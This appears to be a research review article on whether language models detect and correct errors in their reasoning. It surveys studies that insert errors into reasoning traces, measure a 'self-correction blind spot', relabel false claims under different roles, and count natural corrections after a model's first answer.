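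Another alteration left the correct calculation in place and added a statement that the problem's author thought the result was something else. Average accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. This suggests that a false value is most harmful when it replaces the true one, because the model then has to redo the calculation to find the mistake. Most models use the right value when both are in the text.

The added claim could still lead to a wrong answer indirectly. In a problem about adding 5 squats a day, the claim was that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it reinterpreted the question to mean that the daily increase grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

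Changing the units lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The inserted line could be true, as in "10 × 16 minutes = 9600 seconds", but GPT-4o mini then answered 9,600 to a question that asked for minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution about this category because many of the questions don't specify a unit. Leaving out steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by 0.4.

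The stronger models treated the opening as work that someone had handed them to check. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also pointed to an error in "the partial solution". Checking someone else's work may be easier for a model than checking its own.

### When a whole line of thought is wrong

Models recovered much less well when researchers inserted long passages. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed a complete line of thought at the start of a model's reasoning. Each passage either rambled without content, solved an unrelated problem, solved a slightly different version of the question, or attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer. The main tests used R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. In the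 worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Their wrong-answer passages were very different from a single wrong step. In one question, the model is given a polynomial's values at 2 to 7 and has to find its value at 8, which is 3/56. The inserted passage contains a calculation that gives 1/9, a statement that the calculation is trustworthy, and 1/9 as the final answer. To recover, the model would have to reopen a solution that looks finished. The test was also harder because the experimenters dropped every question that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that generated the passages, answered correctly in all five attempts.

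The same models could usually recognise unhelpful passages when asked. When asked whether a passage had solved the given question or a different one, the larger models were almost always right about the unrelated passages. They did poorly on the wrong-answer passages, which they judged much less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch.

That recognition often failed to carry over into the model's own reasoning. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70B model had started from the first tenth of an unrelated passage. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. It re-evaluated its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but it was checking details of the wrong problem. In 30 successes, the model noticed the mismatch while reasoning in 16, returned to the question only in its final response in 9, and was right by chance in 5.

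Larger models did worse with these short unrelated passages, and the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong answer or a full-length solution to an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

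In a related test of 15 open-weight models, Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted each model's reasoning with the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for another problem. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of cases, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, recovered in 33.4%.

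### Why the results disagree

The size of the insertion explains much of the disagreement between studies, since some of them tested the same models. In mathematics tests by von Recum and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B succeeded between 94.9% and 98.9% of the time after one sentence of unrelated reasoning. In Li and Goyal's tests, it succeeded 73.5% of the time after a fifth of an unrelated trace. The comparison is rough because the problems and scoring differ, but the model clearly could return to the question when the distraction was short. A longer passage contains more text that may lead the model to continue it.

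What comes before the insertion also matters. Von Recum and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' set-up because it includes none of the model's own reasoning, which they say makes it resemble an attack through the prompt. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, the model wrote about the first tenth or more of the trace, so it had a sound start to go back to.

The effect of an error's position depends on how long the solution is. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and found the opposite pattern from the long-trace tests. An error in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% for an error in the second step. In such a short solution, the last step usually produces the answer, so the model has little left to write in which it could catch the error. A reasoning model 90% of the way through a long trace may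 already have reached the right answer and be checking it.

Training also affects recovery, though the term "reasoning model" is too broad to predict how well a model recovers. R1 recovered far more often than the conventional models tested alongside it. But AM-Thinking-32B is also a reasoning model, trained on other models' traces and then with reinforcement learning. In controlled training runs, Li and Goyal found that a model trained on another model's traces inherits that model's weakness at recovering, even if all the traces reach the correct answer. Reinforcement learning improved recovery after further training on examples had stopped helping.

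The choice of problems may matter as much as any of these. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered steps in Gemma 2 9B's reasoning traces on questions it had answered correctly. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

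The alterations were numerical on GSM8K and verbal on the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also tried the missing combinations. Verbal alterations on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and numerical ones on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of alteration. The model can often work out the answer to an easy problem without the altered step, but it depends more on what it has already written when the problem is hard.

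The larger reasoning models had near-perfect scores, but von Recum and colleagues tested them only on problems that all nine models had already solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters. Those problems must have been easy for QwQ-32B, and its recovery rate could be much lower on problems near the limit of its ability.

Two results don't fully fit this account. Gemma 2 27B scored only 12.1% on GSM8K after Silver and colleagues made single changes, although the smaller Gemma 2 9B rarely went wrong on the same dataset in Jia and Mu's test. In Silver and colleagues' tests, errors also did relatively less harm on harder problems. LLaMA 3.3 70B kept 70% of its normal accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 45% on GSM8K.

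Recovery rates depend on the edits, so differences in the edits may explain why the rates differ. Silver and colleagues told their editing model to make a change that would alter the answer, and showed it an example in which the next calculation also used the false figure. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in one step, which could leave correct figures nearby or affect a number that the rest of the solution didn't need. Similarly, the answer to a MATH-500 problem may depend less on the first 100 tokens of the solution.

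The final answers do not show how often models flagged the error, either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, also finds that models often answer correctly after an inserted error corrupts the written reasoning. Jia and Mu used a model to classify their continuations and varied its instructions. Among continuations that had not followed the error, the share it labelled as silent recoveries ranged from 4% to 89%. The share of wrong answers stayed the same.

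### Do inserted errors give themselves away?

An inserted error may be easier to catch than a natural one because the model would probably not have written it. Models have some ability to recognise text they did not write. The 2026 paper *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that models given further training after their initial training on text recognise and react to their own output. In one of its tests, the model is told that there is a 50% chance that someone else wrote the start of its response and is asked to look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, which is easier than noticing an insertion without a warning. Von Recum and colleagues also trained probes on models' activations, and these distinguished reworded traces from original ones with up to 99.6% accuracy.

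The models responded to the content of inserted steps as well as to their style. In the long-trace experiments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote both the correct and the wrong steps, but the wrong ones caused considerably more doubt, which unfamiliar wording alone would not explain. Correct steps did cause some false alarms. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, responded to one with "Wait", then confirmed that it was right.

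Recovery can also be harder when the model didn't write the text itself. QwQ 32B Preview caught far fewer errors in openings it hadn't written than in its own, and rewording suppressed doubt in several of the R1-Distill models. Li and Goyal used distractions in each model's own style, and many models still failed to recover. An unfamiliar style can therefore raise or lower the measured recovery rate, depending on the model.

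A larger problem is that inserted errors resemble sampling slips rather than mistaken beliefs, even when their style matches the model's perfectly. If an experimenter changes 1.2 to 1.5, the model that wrote 1.2 still gives 1.2 a higher probability. Testing only on solved problems makes this imbalance worse, because the model is least likely to have a relevant mistaken belief about those. High recovery rates in these experiments are good evidence that some models can repair slips, but they are little evidence about whether models can repair errors that come from misunderstanding the question or lacking a fact.

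Without the requirement that the model can solve the problem, however, a wrong answer might only mean that the problem was too hard. To create better errors, Silver and colleagues suggest running the model directly, so that the experimenter can see the probability of each possible next token and choose a wrong continuation that has a high probability. Such an error would resemble one the model would make on its own, and it might sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. They could not do this because they used the models through commercial services that did not show those probabilities.

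## The same error in the model's own words and in someone else's

To distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, Tsui gives a model the same error, word for word, in two places. In one version, the error is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from it. In the other, the error is in the user's turn with the question, and the model begins a new reply.

In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied error is "The answer is 3." When that sentence was in the model's turn, the model ended its turn without adding anything. When it was in the user's turn, the model replied that the answer is 2 and explained why.

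### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui calls the difference between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own error / accuracy with user's error)

Accuracy is the share of samples in which the model reaches the right final answer, so it includes silent recoveries. "Own error" means an error placed in the model's turn, although the model didn't write it. If a model is right 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 0.645, or 64.5%. A blind spot of zero means the position of the error makes no difference to accuracy, and a negative blind spot means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

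The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even for a weak model that had little accuracy to lose. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 18.1% to 2.0%, a loss of 16 points and a blind spot of 89%. On another, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 42.7%, a loss of 57 points but a blind spot of only 57%.

Tsui used three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 added one mistake to each solution, in reading the problem, planning or carrying out the plan. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder math problems, each with a real error made by a language model other than the one being tested.

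The main experiment covered 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode off. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. These are the average accuracies, including the results when Tsui added a single word after the error:

| Where the error is | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
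| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. When the error was in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered 97.6% of the SCLI5 questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, answered 0.4% correctly. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% on tasks involving logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Two closed models had somewhat smaller blind spots on the three main datasets, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

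The two versions differ in more than whose turn contains the error. A model is likely to stop after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, because the turn looks finished, but it has to write something when the same sentence is in the user's turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the speaker and the position in the conversation separately. Some of the 64.5% may therefore come from models stopping early rather than from leniency towards their own words.

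### What "Wait" does, and where correction comes from

Adding "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. On SCLI5, models did slightly better with "Wait" after an error in their own turn than with the error in the user's turn. Once "Wait" is added, the model's response can't end at the error, and in ordinary text people often write the word before they recheck something. Von Recum and colleagues saw almost no gain from adding "Wait" after wrong steps, but the reasoning models they tested already recovered from nearly all of them.

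The result shows that many models could correct these errors once "Wait" made them continue in a doubtful tone, but not that they had detected the errors beforehand, since the experimenter decided where to put the word. The accuracies cover only text that contained an error, so they leave out any harm that "Wait" might do after a correct answer.

Tsui traces the missing habit to training data. In five datasets for training conventional assistants, the median example contained none of the words that Tsui counted as correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", and the 95th percentile was only one. In two datasets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Much of that difference may come from length, because reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary answers, and "But" and "However" have many uses besides correction. Still, a model trained on almost no examples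 of an assistant contradicting itself has had little chance to learn when to do so.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, yet accuracy on GSM8K-SC with errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking its text rather than more arithmetic.

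The training also made the model less accurate at correcting errors in the user's turn. Its accuracy on these fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on SCLI5 and from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC. This drop shrinks the blind spot even if the model corrects no more of its own errors. Most of the improvement on these two datasets was real, but the 76.0% figure somewhat overstates it.

Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. The Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning mode, which allows a comparison within the same network. When the errors were in its own turn, Qwen3-32B corrected an average of 4.5% of them across the three datasets with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the average to 79.3%. The network already had the knowledge needed for the corrections, and the mode determined whether the model used it.

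### Moving the error to the user's side, inside the network

Tsui also recorded the models' activations at the last token of each error in both versions and averaged the difference over many problems. This average gives a direction in the space of activations, which Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Researchers can push activations along such a direction while the model runs, a technique called steering.

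Steering towards the user's side at a single layer made the models correct more errors in their own turn, although the text stayed the same. At the strongest setting, accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 31.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.0% to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains closed 47% and 59% of the gap between each model's accuracy with errors in its own turn and with errors in the user's turn. Steering equally strongly in a random direction gave accuracies of only 2.8% and 19.2%. A direction that Tsui computed on GSM8K-SC also worked on the other two datasets, except where Qwen's blind spot was already small.

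The steering was crude. On SCLI5, Llama reached 48.6% with moderate steering but fell back to 27.3% at the strongest setting. At that setting, it occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message. This fits Tsui's reading that the direction encodes who is speaking. But the direction comes from the same two versions as the behavioural test, so it may also encode whether a turn has just ended.

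"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. It barely moved either model's activations along the conversational-role direction, yet it substantially improved their corrections. The steering evidence covers only these two models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Errors the models really made

Everything so far concerns errors that someone else put in the model's turn. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The errors came from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2.

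| Model | Kind of error | Number of errors | Right answer when the error is in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics, ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, RewardBench 2 | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts, RewardBench 2 | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 138 | 4.3% |

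A blind spot cannot be calculated here because, by definition, the models had corrected none of these errors in their own turn. When the same errors appeared to be the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on its own errors seriously limit the claim that models have a dormant ability to correct themselves. If the ability were merely dormant, moving an error to the user's turn should restore most of it, as it did for inserted errors. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 89.5% of the time on GSM8K-SC when the inserted error was in the user's turn, but only 6.4% of the time with its own errors from ProcessBench. The comparison is rough because ProcessBench includes some very hard problems, but when Tsui removed its two hardest sources, the figure was still only 12.5%.

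The difference makes sense if inserted errors mostly resemble slips. The natural errors in this test were those the model had left uncorrected while writing, so the sample excluded any slips it caught at the time. Many of the remaining errors probably came from mistaken beliefs, which the model still holds when the text moves to another turn.

But the other 89% to 96% are ambiguous, because a model may have failed for lack of knowledge or may have had the knowledge and still accepted the user's solution. A different request might have drawn out more corrections. Tsui therefore treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

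Some of the successes may not involve detection either. A model that solves one in ten problems of this difficulty might reach 10% by starting again. Ruling that out would require knowing how often the models solve the same problems when given only the question.

The 64.5% measures how much an experimental change matters for errors that the models can usually correct. As Tsui points out, it does not estimate how often models miss their errors in normal use. The natural-error test suggests that, at least for small models, errors they can usually correct are a minority of those they leave uncorrected.

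### One false claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked whether the label on a claim affects how openly a model rejects it. They used a format in which models write their reasoning inside marked "thought" blocks. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a new thought, let the model continue for two turns, and kept only the problems on which the model never said the claim was wrong.

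They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the original thought. In the other conditions, they repeated the claim verbatim before this request, as a user's message, a calculator's output or a "memory" entry in a system message, which normally carries a developer's instructions or background information. One user message also began with "Wait". A judge model then decided whether the tested model explicitly named the claim and rejected it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured whether the model flagged the error, while Tsui measured whether it recovered from it.

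They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. These are eight of them:

| Model and task | Flagged in baseline | Flagged with the best label | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | User |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7% | Memory |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 70.0% | Memory |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | User |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | User or memory |
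| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), arithmetic | 53.3% | 83.3% | Memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | 90.0% | Memory |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | User or memory |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 30 problems, the 23-point gain amounts to seven problems, and picking the best of four labels makes each gain look larger. Some labels had little effect. For example, presenting the claim as a calculator's output raised Llama's flagging rate in arithmetic by only 3.3 points.

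The wording of the audit request also mattered. For Qwen2.5-72B in arithmetic, the gain for the memory label was 53.3 points with the standard request and 6.7, 26.7, 30.0 and 40.0 points with four other wordings. The direction of the effect is fairly secure for this model, but its size is uncertain.

Reasoning models generally had less room to improve because they flagged more errors in the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label. The increase for gpt-oss-20B was not significant. But Qwen3-30B gained 30 points with reasoning on, so reasoning training doesn't always remove the effect.

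### Right answers that leave the error standing

When the models failed to flag the false claim, they usually worked out the answer again and still solved the problem, but left the claim uncorrected. In the arithmetic baseline, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the claim 16.7% of the time but reached the right final answer 76.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged it and was right 70.0% of the time.

Showing the claim again under a new label did not significantly change either model's accuracy. With the memory label, Llama's flagging rate rose to 86.7%. Its accuracy was 56.7%, lower than in the baseline, but the difference could be due to chance. With the calculator label, Llama answered correctly in 86.7% of trials but flagged the claim in only 3.3%, so its traces usually contained a correct answer after a false claim it had not corrected.

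This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, in which moving the error to the user's turn greatly improved accuracy. The audit request probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues sent the model a new message telling it to look for mistakes in every condition, including the baseline, while Tsui's own-turn version included no new message. In that version, Llama 3.3 70B was right 27.5% of the time on GSM8K-SC, compared with 70.0% on similar problems after an audit request. A request to check may be enough to recover many correct answers, while the label mainly affects whether the model says what was wrong.

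In Chen and colleagues' baseline, the model received a new prompt before it flagged anything, so they tested something closer to a second look at its own work, not a single pass. Even then, some models rarely named the error.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models can check the claim but don't identify and reject it as a part of their own reasoning. Results from three requests that expressed more distrust support this. When the claim appeared only in its own thought, Qwen2.5-72B flagged it at most 23.3% of the time, even if the request warned that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong. The model often recalculated the answer without mentioning the claim.

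### Repetition, emphasis and the meaning of a label

The relabelled claim differs from the baseline in several ways at once. It appears twice, the second copy comes just before the audit request, and a message boundary sets it apart. Any of these could draw attention to the error. Chen and colleagues tested them separately on Qwen2.5-72B, using the same 30 arithmetic problems:

| How the second copy appears | Flagged |
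|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In another thought block | 23.3% |
| In plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| In a neutral tag with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, tagged "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system message, tagged "context" or "reference" | 53.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

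Repeating the claim in another thought added 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Setting it apart without giving it a role added 17 to 23 points. Emphasis therefore accounts for perhaps two fifths of the full 53-point gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to the role.

The nonsense-tag test complicates that conclusion. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better than brackets with no role, so the role by itself seems to have added little. The large gains came from tags such as "memory" and "retrieved", which suggest that the claim originated outside the current line of reasoning, so the label's meaning may matter more than the role for this model.

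The repetition test may also understate the effect of seeing the claim twice. A second copy inside the model's own thoughts can look like confirmation, which could cancel the benefit of making the claim more noticeable. However the claim was labeled, the researchers had already found the error and placed it right before asking the model to look for one.

A more basic limitation is that Chen and colleagues relabelled only false claims, so they could not count how often models wrongly flag correct ones. They name this as the next thing to measure. Until someone measures it, the higher flagging rates could mean that models are better at telling true claims from false ones when the claims come from outside, that they are readier to disagree with outside statements, or both.

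In a reverse test, Qwen2.5-72B did treat the two sources very differently. On arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thought, but at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. But adoption rose from 3.3% to 70% when one sentence told the model to trust the memory entry without checking it.

### Whether a prefilled error counts as the model's own

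A model may process text placed in its turn differently from text it actually wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* compared five large models from different developers on answers that each of them had written to the same questions. Every answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and each model was more certain about the next token when the answer was its own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Tsui's experiment changes who appears to be speaking, so it doesn't show how the model would treat the same error if it had actually written it.

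Models may be more lenient toward work they actually wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to rate the same code as more correct when it appears in their own turn, especially if they wrote it. Tests that insert errors into a model's turn could therefore overstate how well models judge their own work.

Outsiders can't repeat Tsui's comparison on many of the newest closed models. The closed models in Tsui's and Chen and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic rejects prefilling on Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and an earlier Anthropic guide gives the same restriction for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. By default, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also return an error if someone edits earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. OpenAI lets developers pass its models' reasoning back in later turns in encrypted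 form, which leaves experimenters no readable step to alter.

An experimenter could still put a false statement in an earlier visible reply, leave out the hidden reasoning and ask one of these models to review the reply. That would resemble the test by Chen and colleagues, but the request would start a new turn. Testing whether such a model corrects an inserted error while it is still writing would require the kind of access its developer has.

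## How often models correct themselves in ordinary reasoning

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Partway through a problem, the model wrote "Wait" and went back to re-evaluate its solution step by step. A single example can't show how often this happens or helps. Researchers have since searched large numbers of unaltered reasoning traces, in which every error is the model's own.

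### After the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what that extra writing achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) working on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that stated or directly implied an answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. Kang and colleagues called the text between one answer and the next a reflection.

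Over 90% of reflections confirmed a right answer or repeated a wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first and final answers. Both figures understate how often models recover from a wrong answer, because most reflections followed answers that were already right.

Dividing the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a fairer measure. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so it gained 3.5 points out of a possible 18.8, or 19%. The last three columns give this share for each model, calculated from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report:

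| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Share gained, all five sets | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | −3% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 0% | 45% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
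| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 4% | 67% |

These are net figures because each right answer that a model made wrong cancels a wrong answer that it corrected. The true recovery rates are therefore at least this high.

The models recovered far more often on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. One likely reason is that a larger share of wrong answers to easier problems come from slips, which the model can repair, rather than from gaps in its knowledge.

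Measurement error may also explain part of the difference. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the extracted answers. On MATH-500, only 4.8% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers were wrong, so mistaking even a few intermediate results for answers would noticeably inflate the number of apparent corrections.

The models also did much of their rechecking on easier problems, where they needed it least. Six of the eight stated more answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Magistral Small averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

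### Before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method misses any correction that a model makes before its first answer. If a model wrote the wrong overtime rate in the pay problem and fixed it two lines later, before working out a total, Kang and colleagues would record a right first answer and no correction. On hard problems, most of the reasoning comes before the first answer. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first answer and 3,450 after it.

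The wrong first answers are therefore errors the model missed in whatever checking it had already done. This helps explain why the rates in the table are so far below the rate of about 93% at which R1 recovered from errors inserted into short solutions. Tsui's collection of natural errors was also biased toward errors the model had already missed.

The same gap in the method affects Kang and colleagues' conclusion about training. They compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflections, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. They conclude that the training mainly improved the first attempt rather than self-correction. But a first attempt can run to thousands of tokens and include many retractions, so better checking along the way would also improve the first answer.

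A second experiment tested whether models learn to correct answers from examples of corrected answers. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Qwen3-8B's traces for about 6,000 problems. In one version, every trace included a wrong answer that Qwen3-8B later corrected. In another, every trace only reconfirmed a right answer, and three more versions mixed the two kinds. The proportion of corrections made little difference. Across the five versions, Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% to 5.9% of the time and Qwen2.5 did so 3.6% to 4.6% of the time, with no clear trend. So the rechecking habit that Tsui's training seems to have taught may not depend on real corrections in the training traces.

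Even so, what a model writes after its first answer can improve accuracy a little. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the model wrote 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points.

### Changes of course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, including before the first answer. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They sampled more than a million traces at different stages of training. All three models worked on MATH-500, and the smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. GPT-4o labelled the traces in which a model signalled a change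 of course, with a word such as "wait" or "actually", and switched to a different strategy.

GPT-4o detected changes of course in 6.31% of reasoning traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 2.57% of the time when it changed course, compared with 16.44% when it didn't.

That comparison is misleading because it pools very different tasks. The model changed course in 14.3% of Rush Hour traces, 2.6% of mathematics traces and 1.2% of crossword traces. Rush Hour supplied more than four fifths of this model's changes of course, and the model solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles, so the 2.57% mostly reflects how hard those puzzles were.

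In mathematics alone, the model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed course and 32.7% when it didn't, a gap of about 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for which problem the model was solving, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. More than half of the original gap arose because the model changed course more often on problems it usually failed. On crosswords, traces with a change of course were more accurate, but after the same adjustment the difference could be due to chance.

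Even the remaining 8.3 points don't show that changing course does harm, because on a single problem there is more reason to change course when an attempt is going badly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, and 60 go straight to the right answer. The other 40 go wrong, and the model changes course in 10 of them and reaches the right answer in 3 of those 10. Its accuracy is then 30% when it changes course (3 of 10) and 67% when it doesn't (60 of 90), even though changing course added three right answers and lost none.

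d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a mechanism for self-correction. Their data fit that reading, but would also fit a weak form of self-correction that operates mainly when an attempt is already failing.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but they report that it changed course in 4.96% of its traces in one part of the paper and in at most 0.25% in another. When R1 didn't change course, it was right only 54% of the time, while Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% accuracy for a later version on the same problem set. The test conditions or the scoring probably lowered R1's measured accuracy.

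### Telling the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then prompted the changes themselves. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model a second time on every sample, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. That figure covers all the samples. The gain was larger in the fifth of cases where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

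The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, which is 23% of each group. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that began at 90% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates would fall to about 72%. A more accurate model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the example shows why a gain from reconsideration doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Because the added sentence makes this a second pass, the 8.41-point gain doesn't measure what the model catches on its own.

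### Checking without finding the cause

What models do when they recheck their work helps explain why they correct so little. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 categories, labelling 9,841 by hand and the rest with a model. When R1 reflected on its work, it mostly reviewed earlier steps for errors, and much more rarely explained why an attempt had failed or changed its strategy as a result.

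R1 made a fuller correction on one geometry problem. The question gave the area of a quadrilateral inside a triangle as 288, but R1 had used coordinates that made the whole triangle's area only 81. R1 detected the contradiction, determined that the coordinates came from code for drawing the diagram and were not to scale, and started again.

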